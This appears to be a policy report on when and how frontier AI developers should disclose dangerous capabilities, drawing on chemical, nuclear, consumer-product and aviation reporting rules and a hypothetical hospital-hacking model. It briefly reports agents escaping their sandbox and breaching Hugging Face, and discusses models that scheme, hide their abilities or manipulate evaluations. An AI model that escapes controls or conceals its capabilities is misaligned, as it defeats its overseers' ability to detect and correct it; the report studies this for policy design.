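A company can ask the CPSC not to reveal that it has filed a report. Under the 2005 text of the CPSC's rules, this protection ended once staff had made a preliminary decision about the hazard. The Act also generally stops the commission from publishing a report's contents until it has taken formal action, agreed on a remedy with the company or found that public safety requires publication. These limits make companies less afraid to report, but consumers may go on using a dangerous product while officials and the company negotiate.

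The maximum civil penalty is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did over dehumidifiers made by the Chinese company Gree. The US executives who sold the dehumidifiers had learned by September 2012 that the machines could catch fire, but the companies waited at least six months to report the danger and kept selling them. Gree's companies agreed to a $91 million criminal settlement in 2021, and a jury convicted two of the executives of failing to report in 2023. They were the first individuals convicted of that crime under the Act.

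A Consumer Product Safety Commission handbook, reproduced in Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, calls companies' reports invaluable because companies often learn of problems long before the commission does. Frontier AI developers also often learn of problems long before regulators do. But an unreleased AI model has no customers to complain about it, whereas a manufacturer that ignores complaints about fires will probably face more of them, along with insurers and fire investigators.

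### Reactor parts

The nuclear rule in 10 CFR Part 21 applies to companies that build or run nuclear facilities and to those that supply parts on which a facility's safety depends. They must report a defect that could cause a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety, even if the part has not failed in use.

Under Part 21, a company discovers a possible defect when it completes the first document identifying it. The company then has 60 days to determine whether the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish in that time, it must send the NRC an interim report. After the evaluation, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and send a full written report within 30. These deadlines prevent a company from sitting on a documented concern indefinitely, but the first notice can still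 take almost ten weeks.

A valve maker may know that its valve sticks without knowing what a stuck valve would do in a particular reactor. If a supplier can't evaluate a defect itself, it must tell its customers within five working days so that they can. Similarly, the developer in the hospital case knows what its model did to a program but little about how hospitals have set up their networks. The valve maker, however, has a list of customers, and Part 21 requires the written report to state how many defective parts are in use and where they are.

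The NRC publishes most of these reports, though companies can ask it to withhold proprietary details. It can fine a director or responsible officer personally for knowingly and consciously failing to notify it. Even so, the NRC's inspector general found in 2011 that operators of more than a quarter of US reactors did not routinely report defects under Part 21 unless the defects had also caused an event reportable under other rules. The inspector general blamed unclear guidance. Staff at those plants were in effect treating a duty to report dangers as a duty to report incidents, and the same could easily happen under an AI law that contained both duties.

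### Pilots' near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems. Many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, add many of the reports to a public database, and alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards.

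Nobody has to file a report, so there is no penalty for silence. Pilots who do report get two kinds of protection. Regulations bar the FAA from using the report against them, and if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that:

- they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have
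- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years

The immunity therefore covers an honest mistake that did not lead to an accident. The FAA can still record the violation, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Those figures show that pilots trust the system, but not what share of near misses they report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study that found the FAA received reports, through its various channels, of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. That share is impressive, but pilots may report their own mistakes, such as descending too early, less often because these are harder to admit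 than hitting a bird.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also finds that few reporting systems are meant both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because the threat of fines discourages reporting. Aviation does both by giving learning and punishment to different agencies. A similar arrangement might have helped with the dozens of losses of control that OpenAI experienced during testing. But protecting the reporter's identity would be harder in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can make a report anonymous by removing a few details. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an expert could often guess which one wrote a report.

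Pilots also have a personal reason to report near misses, because their own crew could be the next to make the mistake. But an AI company may see its near misses mainly as a threat to its reputation.

### How AI differs from a chemical

A chemical company can compare some test results with a published number. The EPA considers a chemical highly toxic if an oral dose of less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals. The company should report that result regardless of how many people might be exposed to the chemical. If the lethal dose is between 50 and 500 milligrams per kilogram, the decision depends on exposure, and if it is above 500, the result is not normally reportable. Two competent laboratories that run this test on the same chemical should get broadly similar results.

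There is no comparable number for a model's ability to break into software, because the result depends so much on elicitation. This matters less for a duty like section 8(e), which requires companies to report evidence of danger rather than prove that a product is safe. If a model has broken into a copy of the hospital program, it can do so, at least with the help it had in that test. Doubts about elicitation mostly concern tests that a model fails, which a company would not have to report.

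Those doubts matter more when a developer has tested too little to find anything. Section 8(e) does not solve that problem for chemicals either, so the EPA uses a separate section of the Act to order companies to run tests. No US federal law gives an agency the same power over frontier models.

Chemicals also change less than AI models do. PFOA was the same substance in 2001 as in 1981, so DuPont's blood results were still informative when the EPA saw them. AI developers keep changing their models after testing them, by training them further, giving them new tools or adjusting their safeguards. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one in its safety documents. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the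 model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. A regulator with access to company records could trace such changes, but a single report would not stay accurate for long.

The most serious difference is that publishing information about a dangerous AI capability could help people cause harm. Publishing the fact that PFOA crosses the placenta gave nobody a new way to hurt people. But an attacker could learn how to break into hospital software from a detailed account of how a model did it, and thieves might learn from even a short public notice whose model was worth stealing. The Toxic Substances Control Act's preference for publishing safety studies would therefore be dangerous if applied to AI without changes.

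Keeping reports secret removes an outside check on officials. Environmental groups, unions and other companies can read the EPA's public notices and may notice something that officials have missed. If reports on AI were confidential, outsiders couldn't do this, and a backlog like the EPA's could leave a warning unread by anyone able to act on it.

### What an AI law could borrow

The standard of evidence in section 8(e) and section 15(b) would transfer well to AI. Both require a report when information "reasonably supports" a conclusion of danger, even if the company hasn't finished its research and no one has been injured. A frontier developer could apply the same standard to a successful hacking test. The rules about knowledge would also transfer, because they depend on how companies work rather than what they make. A law could treat a tester's knowledge as the company's, as section 8(e)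 does, and presume after a fixed period that the company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, as the CPSC does.

If applied to AI, some of these deadlines could require a company to report a dangerous capability before it announced the model. Suppose Anthropic's staff had recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability on 24 February 2026, the day they first got access. A deadline like the one for consumer products would have required a report by about 11 March, even if the company had taken the full 10 working days to investigate. The chemical deadline would have fallen on 26 March. Under the nuclear timetable, the company could have waited until after it announced the model on 7 April.

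Aviation's limited immunity could also apply to escapes and other near misses, but it would not fit the hospital test, because nobody in that test made a mistake.

Lawmakers could not copy the EPA's numerical thresholds, its practice of publishing most notices, or the nuclear rule's list of affected parts. They would also have to require updates when a developer changed its model, and assign officials with more time and expertise to read each report. The EPA estimates that its staff spend 3,963 hours a year on these notices, or about seven hours each, which might be long enough to sort a rat study but not to check what a new frontier model can do to a hospital's software.

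## What should trigger a duty to disclose a capability?

An AI law could borrow the "reasonably supports" standard of evidence from US chemical rules, but lawmakers would also have to decide what the evidence must be about. They could choose the amount of computation used to train a model, a test score or other capability threshold, an observable event such as the model's escape, or the developer's own judgment that the risk has materially increased.

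*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of trigger. Officials can verify a mechanical threshold, but it may cover too many models or too few. Criteria based on what a system does are better targeted, but officials must then rely on the developer's own reports.

| Trigger | Does it cover the hospital test? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
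| Training computation | Only by revealing that a large model exists | Add abilities without a large training run |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if the threshold is low enough | Test weakly |
| Observable event | No, because every control worked | Monitor poorly |
| Developer's judgment | Only if the developer considers the result important | Decide that the increase in risk is not material |

### Training computation

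A threshold based on training computation is easy to check, and it applies even to companies that have never tested their models for dangerous capabilities. But the report it triggers, like the EU's notice for large models, contains little beyond the model's size.

The trigger can also miss very capable models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not the threshold of 10²⁶ in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

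*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using more computation when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts

Enough extra computation at run time might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶. None of the laws that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes a duty based on run-time computation. Fine-tuning also typically needs less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could use it to improve a model's hacking skills without coming near the computation threshold.

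The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor basis for deciding which discoveries a company must disclose, though it can still reasonably determine which companies must file regular reports.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold triggers the duty when a model can do a specified thing. In 2025, amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to the bill that became SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds. The final law makes large developers explain their thresholds but has no separate duty to report when a model crosses one.

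The threshold could be a test score, which is easy to check but can be misleading. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results showed that Astra's high score on ExploitBench did not come only from memorization, which OpenAI could not have determined from that score alone.

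*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should at least require developers to report capabilities, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A developer can also keep a score low by giving the model too little time or too few tools. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may optimise their models for a fixed set of tests while behaviour outside those tests changes. Regulators could make such optimisation harder, though not impossible, by rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

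Alternatively, the law could describe the capability in words. A description such as "can break into widely used software through an unknown flaw" stays meaningful when a particular test becomes too easy. But people can disagree about whether a model fits the description, so it needs careful wording.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release under the framework. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so it also needs adequate safeguards during development.

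OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The model in the hospital case would probably not qualify on the evidence of one test, because it broke into only one program, which may not have been well protected. A law that copied OpenAI's threshold would then not require disclosure of the result, even though the hospitals would be in danger.

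Astra shows how much the standard of proof can affect when a duty to disclose begins. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold. A duty triggered by that belief would have begun about 25 days later than one triggered by OpenAI's inability to rule the capability out.

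According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to a preliminary finding by tightening security for Astra, pausing work that did not yet meet the new rules, and monitoring the model whenever it used tools. A preliminary finding that leads a company to stop some of its own research should also be enough to justify a confidential report.

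However, the framework does little to help outsiders check such a finding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not describe the tests behind its thresholds in detail.

Anthropic's policy used to contain something closer to a disclosure trigger, a promise to notify a US government body if a model needed protections stronger than Anthropic's second safety level (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The promise was voluntary, and Pistillo and Stix had pointed out that an earlier version did not make clear when Anthropic would send the notice. Much also depended on the judgment of the chief executive and another senior officer, who made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers'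 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Anthropic (2026) announced a major revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The version in force since July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) provides for Risk Reports and for outside experts to review them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

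Companies also describe the same danger in very different ways. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes their thresholds for AI that can automate AI research. One is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and another is a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. A model might do the junior researcher's job without speeding up the whole field, so two developers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about whether their model meets the threshold. Legislators who want comparable reports will have to set common thresholds.

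### Reporting before the red line

Pistillo and Stix propose dividing the path to a dangerous capability into zones. The path ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The earlier zones contain precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. In their analogy, a thief must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and must pick locks before getting into a vault.

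They illustrate the idea with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and about people's ability to affect it. In later zones, it can reason about hiding its goals, then pursue them covertly and lie about its abilities. Finally, it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing. Some reports need to come early because once a model can hide its abilities, the developer can no longer trust a reassuring result on any other test.

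For hospital software, the zones might be:

1. explaining a known flaw
2. finding an unknown flaw
3. turning an unknown flaw into a working exploit
4. carrying out an entire attack on a hospital's network

The developer would report when its model entered a new zone. The model in the hospital case has reached the third zone, so the authority would learn of it before the model could carry out a whole attack alone.

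Zones give less warning when models improve suddenly. Officials reading a report on Claude Opus 4.6 would have learned that a model could occasionally exploit flaws in Firefox, but probably not that Mythos Preview would do it routinely. The lowest zones also cover almost every modern model, so a legal duty would have to start at a higher zone. Pistillo and Stix want developers to agree on common zones, which would be difficult but would make developers' reports easier to compare.

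*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument about a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Under the proposal, technical staff would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to justify stopping development. The paper recommends especially cautious reporting thresholds while researchers are still learning how to test models.

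The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve, how long people need to respond, and how far a test might underestimate a model:

reporting threshold = intolerable level − (monthly progress × months needed to respond) − possible test error

Suppose experts could measure hacking ability on a 100-point scale and considered a score of 80 intolerable. Suppose also that models improve by 5 points a month, software makers need four months to protect hospitals, and tests may underestimate a model by up to 10 points. The reporting threshold should then be 80 − 20 − 10 = 50. A model that scored 50 might really be at 60, and its successors could reach 80 just as the software makers finished. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the threshold would have to fall to 30.

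Nobody has such a scale, and real progress is less regular. But a law that requires a report only when the danger becomes intolerable leaves no time to respond.

### Observable events

Lawmakers could instead require a report when a model escapes its controls, attacks an outside computer, or has its weights stolen. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that these events trigger reporting under California's law, whether or not they cause harm, because they are easier to prove than a general claim about capability.

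An event can give useful warning if the developer notices it quickly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. The system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the law had required OpenAI to notify an authority within a day of the alert, the deadline would have fallen at least six hours before the breach. But the new system was not running in July. Unless the law also requires reasonable monitoring, an event trigger gives companies an incentive not to look for such events.

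Near misses are also much more common than injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites one healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. If AI followed a similar pattern, officials could learn a lot before anyone was hurt, but they might have a very large number of reports to review.

The industry worries about that volume of reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that not every near miss or warning sign should require a formal report. This is a good objection to requiring a full investigation each time a model tries to escape its sandbox, but a weaker one to requiring a short notice when a model escapes.

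Drafters must also be careful with exceptions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the key was also stolen, and states that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that exempted "authorised testing" could create a similar loophole. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an authorised test.

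Even a well-drafted event trigger would still miss the hospital result.

### The developer's judgment

A law could also require a report whenever the developer concludes that a model has materially increased the risk of severe harm. This would cover risks that legislators did not anticipate, including those from abilities that are not on any official list. The people who work with the model may recognise that such an ability matters before anyone has designed a test for it.

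The weakness is that the company decides whether its own discovery matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* gives an example from the US car industry, where the rules were unclear about which defect-related documents manufacturers had to provide. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems that officials had identified. An AI developer could likewise argue that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last one, or avoid writing down any conclusion.

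It would help to base the duty on what a reasonable developer would have concluded from the same information, rather than on what the developer believed. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as "material", so this standard works better alongside specific triggers than as the only trigger. A developer that finds a capability on the official list should have to report it even if the developer considers it immaterial.

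### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose developers test 200 model versions, 10 of which are dangerous. They could use a loose test that flags many versions or a strict one that flags few:

| | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous versions it catches | 80% | 50% |
| Share of safe versions it wrongly flags | 10% | 2% |
| True reports | 8 | 5 |
| False reports | 19 | About 4 |
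| Dangerous versions missed | 2 | 5 |

The loose test misses two dangerous versions and the strict test misses five, but about 70% of the loose test's reports are false. Which test is better depends on how serious a false report is compared with a missed dangerous version.

Suppose each report costs the company and the authority $50,000 between them, about ten times the EPA's estimate of what a company spends on a chemical notice. The loose test leads to about 18 more reports, which cost $900,000 in total and reveal three more dangerous versions, at $300,000 each. If such a version could cause $1 billion of damage, the extra reports are worth the money if an early report lowers the chance of that damage by more than 0.03 percentage points.

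The calculation changes if every report automatically delays a release. If a delay costs the developer $20 million, the loose test's 15 or so additional false alarms would cost $300 million, or $100 million for each additional dangerous version it finds. That might still be worthwhile, but developers would have a strong reason to dispute results or test less. A government should therefore require much less evidence for a report than for an order to stop a release.

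If only false alarms and misses matter, the loose test is better whenever a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio rises as danger becomes rarer, so if only one version in 200 were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 53 times as bad. Even that condition is easy to meet when the report is cheap and confidential and the capability could kill dozens of people.

These percentages are invented. The real ones would be hard to measure because a dangerous version that every test misses looks just like a safe one. The errors may also be related, since all versions of a model that is good at hiding its abilities may pass the test.

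A very low threshold could eventually overwhelm the authority, as the EPA's backlog of chemical notices shows. The authority should be able to handle twenty-seven reports, but it would not be able to handle a report on every minor test result. It could raise a threshold if most of the resulting reports turned out to be useless.

### When should the report arrive?

Pistillo and Stix think developers should disclose a precursory capability when they first identify it, before release. They consider even the EU's two-week deadline for notices about large models rather late. Reporting at discovery gives officials the most time, but the first report may be incomplete. For severe incidents, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* suggests that the company send a short notice quickly and add details as it investigates, an approach that would also suit capabilities.

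Quarterly reports are too slow for urgent news, but they can reveal gaps in testing if developers must list the tests that found no danger and the capabilities they did not test for.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring reports every quarter and after a set increase in "effective compute", which counts both additional computation and improvements in training methods. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for evaluations each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a report whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list, so that sudden discoveries are reported before the next scheduled round.

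Another natural trigger is the point just before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. A law could require the company to send the authority a summary of each review, which would add little work.

The law would have to define when internal deployment begins, or a company could call its everyday use of a model "testing". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests asking whether the organisation relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists particularly sensitive tasks, including AI research, safety research and the maintenance of a developer's core infrastructure. A company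 that used a model for any of these tasks could not plausibly claim that it was only testing the model.

A report just before release can contain the most complete evidence, but it comes late, and developers never release some models.

The best arrangement is probably a short report soon after the developer discovers a dangerous capability, a fuller one before internal deployment, and a quarterly statement of what the developer has and has not tested. A report before release could then update the earlier ones.

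### Which models should the duty cover?

SB 53 requires an incident report only if the incident involves a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the public does not know whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. The institute proposes requiring frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. The same approach would work for disclosing capabilities, since a dangerous capability poses the same risk to hospitals however much computation the developer used.

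Attaching the duty to the developer also prevents a company from avoiding it by renaming a model or splitting its work among several smaller models. But the duty would still miss a small company that had never trained a frontier model and had fine-tuned someone else's to break into software. The law could require any company that discovers a listed capability to report it, and require quarterly statements only from frontier developers. A small company would then have nothing to file unless it found a listed capability.

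To deal with changes that developers make after testing, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for models that are already available to the public:

- a large change in capability or in what the model refuses to do, which would require a full new evaluation
- a measurable drift in the model's behaviour, which would require updated documents
- a change to another part of the system, such as its tools, instructions or safety filters, which the provider would have to log and disclose

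The same triggers could cover unreleased models. A model that failed the hospital test in May might pass in June after the developer gave it better debugging tools, even though its weights had not changed. If such a change made an earlier report misleading, the developer should have to correct the report.

The list of reportable capabilities will also become outdated. If only the legislature can change it, a new danger may go unreported for a year or more. An agency could update the list faster, as the Institute for Law & AI recommends for California's incident categories. The agency should also be able to remove capabilities that have become common, because more reports that AI models can find simple programming errors would not be useful. To keep companies from lobbying quietly for higher thresholds, the agency could publish its reasons for each change, leaving out details that would help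 an attacker.

### A sample trigger

A law might put the duty in these words:

> A developer must notify the authority within five working days after information reaches any employee or contractor who can understand its significance, if that information reasonably supports one of these conclusions about a model, released or unreleased: (1) the model can do something on the authority's list of dangerous capabilities with tools and help that a capable attacker could obtain; (2) the model has escaped a control or entered a computer system without permission, or someone has stolen its weights, whether or not anyone suffered harm; or (3) the model has materially increased the risk of severe harm in another way. The developer must send this notice even if it has not finished testing and does not plan to release the model, and must correct the notice if a later change makes it misleading. A frontier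 developer must also tell the authority, every three months and before each new internal deployment, which listed capabilities it has tested for, how thoroughly, and which it has not tested.

Suppose the authority's list includes "breaking into widely used software through a flaw unknown to its maker". In the hospital case, the testers see the model do this on a Monday. Many hospitals use the program, and its maker did not know about the flaw, so the result meets the first condition. The developer must report it by the following Monday and cannot wait past then for a second test, a board meeting or an attack on a real hospital.

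The developer might argue that its testers gave the model special tools. That would matter if the tools included information about the program that no outsider could get, but not if a competent criminal could assemble the same tools. If the model had used a flaw that the program's maker had already announced, the result would not meet the description on this list, although the developer would still have to consider the third condition.

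If the testers had given the model only ten minutes and it had failed, the developer would have no discovery to report. But the developer's next quarterly statement would still have to disclose the ten-minute limit, and an official who read it could ask what the model could do with a whole night.

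## Who should be told, and how much?

If a developer finds that its model can break into hospital software, the software's maker needs to know exactly where the flaw is, hospitals need to know how to protect themselves until a fix arrives, and the government needs to know what else the model might attack. But a criminal could use a description of the flaw against the hospitals, and a competitor could learn from the test records how the developer gets the most out of its models.

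The software industry handles single flaws by first telling the people who can fix them. This is better than telling everyone as little as possible, which would keep the secrets but leave nobody able to act.

### From flaws to capabilities

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, as Mosk describes it, a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker directly, through a programme that pays for reports, or through an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center. The researcher commonly gives the maker 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and the delay keeps attackers from reading about the flaw while the maker works on a fix.

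*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that delaying publication of a software flaw protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can fix it before anyone else finds it, and users can install the fix before attackers work backwards from it to the flaw. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Attackers with capable models can find the same flaw independently, while software companies take about 63 days on average to fix one. The time needed to turn a published fix into a working attack has also fallen from days or weeks to hours.

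In June 2024, a US policy proposal based partly on interviews with 66 experts extended this approach to the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. It has four steps:

1. **Finder:** a developer, hired evaluator, independent researcher or government tester discovers the capability.
2. **Clearing house:** the finder reports it to a central office, preferably in government, which sorts reports by subject and urgency.
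3. **Working group:** the office passes serious reports to defenders led by an agency that knows the field, such as CISA for cyberattacks.
4. **Response:** the defenders check the finding and act on it, for example by repairing software or tightening access to the model.

In the proposal's main example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

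Defenders have to fix as many exploitable flaws as they can before the developer's competitors build models with the same ability.

The proposal estimated that the clearing house would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year, the office could spend 27 hours on each of 1,000 reports or 270 hours on each of 100. Even 27 hours is about four times as long as the EPA spends on a chemical notice.

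Since 2024, the US government has revoked the federal reporting duty that the proposal wanted Congress to strengthen. The case of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 closely resembled the proposal's example, except that Anthropic did most of the coordinating itself. The executive order that followed in June called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, but companies don't have to report capabilities to it.

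A year's head start also looks optimistic now. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier.

### A report in tiers

A law could require one full report to a technical authority and have the authority or the developer prepare shorter versions for everyone else. In the hospital case, the recipients might get the following:

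| Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | The test records, including the tools, time and instructions the model had; who can use the model; how the developer protects it | The model's weights |
| The program's maker | The flaw and a way to reproduce it | The developer's testing methods |
| Hospitals | Protective steps at first, then the fix and a deadline for installing it | The working exploit |
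| The public | A short factual summary, after hospitals have had time to update | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack |

The authority needs the most detail because it must judge how serious the finding is. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face break-in are a good guide to what a full report should contain. They ask what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the models' safeguards differed from those on public models, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and what remains uncertain.

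The developer should tell the program's maker about the flaw without waiting for the authority to read the developer's report, so that a slow official can't delay the repair.

Hospitals are harder to warn because a message to thousands of them is nearly public, and naming the program would tell an attacker where to look. Until a fix exists, the warning should stick to steps any hospital can take, such as disconnecting clinical systems from the internet where possible, checking backups and having staff ready to install an urgent update. Some hospitals will ignore such a vague warning. But if criminals are already using the flaw, secrecy protects nobody, and the authority should name the program immediately.

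Suppose the developer reports the break-in a week after the testers see it, on the last day the sample law in the previous section allows. If the maker needs 30 days to prepare a fix, it arrives on day 37. If hospitals then take 63 days to install it, the last of them are safe on day 100. Landolt and colleagues assume that users install a fix at a steady rate of about 11% a week. At that rate, 78% of hospitals would still be exposed two weeks after the fix came out, though a capable attacker could have worked out the flaw within hours of its release. Getting hospitals to install the fix faster might protect more patients than keeping the report secret for longer.

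### What early access did for the Glasswing firms

Project Glasswing is the best available evidence on what happens when selected defenders get early help. Mosk's November 2026 study covers 13 US organisations with access to Mythos Preview: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models throughout.

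Mosk counted the flaws publicly disclosed each month in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access than at those without. Mosk attributed the difference to Mythos Preview, assuming that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

| Comparison group | Period | Extra growth in disclosed flaws at firms with access |
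|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

The 120% figure amounts to about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an average of 29 before the launch. Mosk found no effect when applying the same method to a false launch date one year earlier, which suggests that the gap between these firms and the comparison group was not already widening. The comparison with non-Chinese firms is probably fairer, since those firms could use other American models, but it covers only two months after the launch and its estimate is much less certain.

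Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level, and the firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. But those teams account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, so some of the growth may have had other causes, such as improvements in publicly available models.

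Firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but this measure covers only flaws that firms had both fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Many flaws may therefore remain unfixed.

The study also followed 7,237 outside researchers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, though part of this decline may have begun earlier. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software, so some of the benefit may have spread to companies without access.

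The number of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. More disclosures can lower this share without preventing any attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. With 36 more disclosures per firm, the total would be 845. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of them, the share would fall to 0.8%.

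Mosk finds no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws. This matters for disclosure policy because critics could reasonably fear that publishing more flaws would lead to more attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Any reduction might also take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before the launch.

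The study supports giving capable firms early access to a model, which goes further than a written warning. It doesn't show that users installed the fixes, or that a small company could have done as well. A company that makes hospital software may have a few programmers and no security team, so it would need help using the model. An AI developer choosing partners from a list of famous technology companies might also overlook it. A clearing house that knew which programs hospitals depend on could suggest such companies to the developer.

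### How long a head start do defenders need?

Landolt and colleagues use game theory to estimate how long a developer should let defenders use a new model before releasing it to everyone. In their game, the developer first chooses the length of this head start, and then a defender and an attacker race to fix or exploit the same flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and users must install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the fix after it ships.

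Each week, a player attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on its model. The average time to finish is the sum of the average waits:

expected weeks = 1 ÷ (weekly chance of success at step 1) + 1 ÷ (weekly chance at step 2) + …

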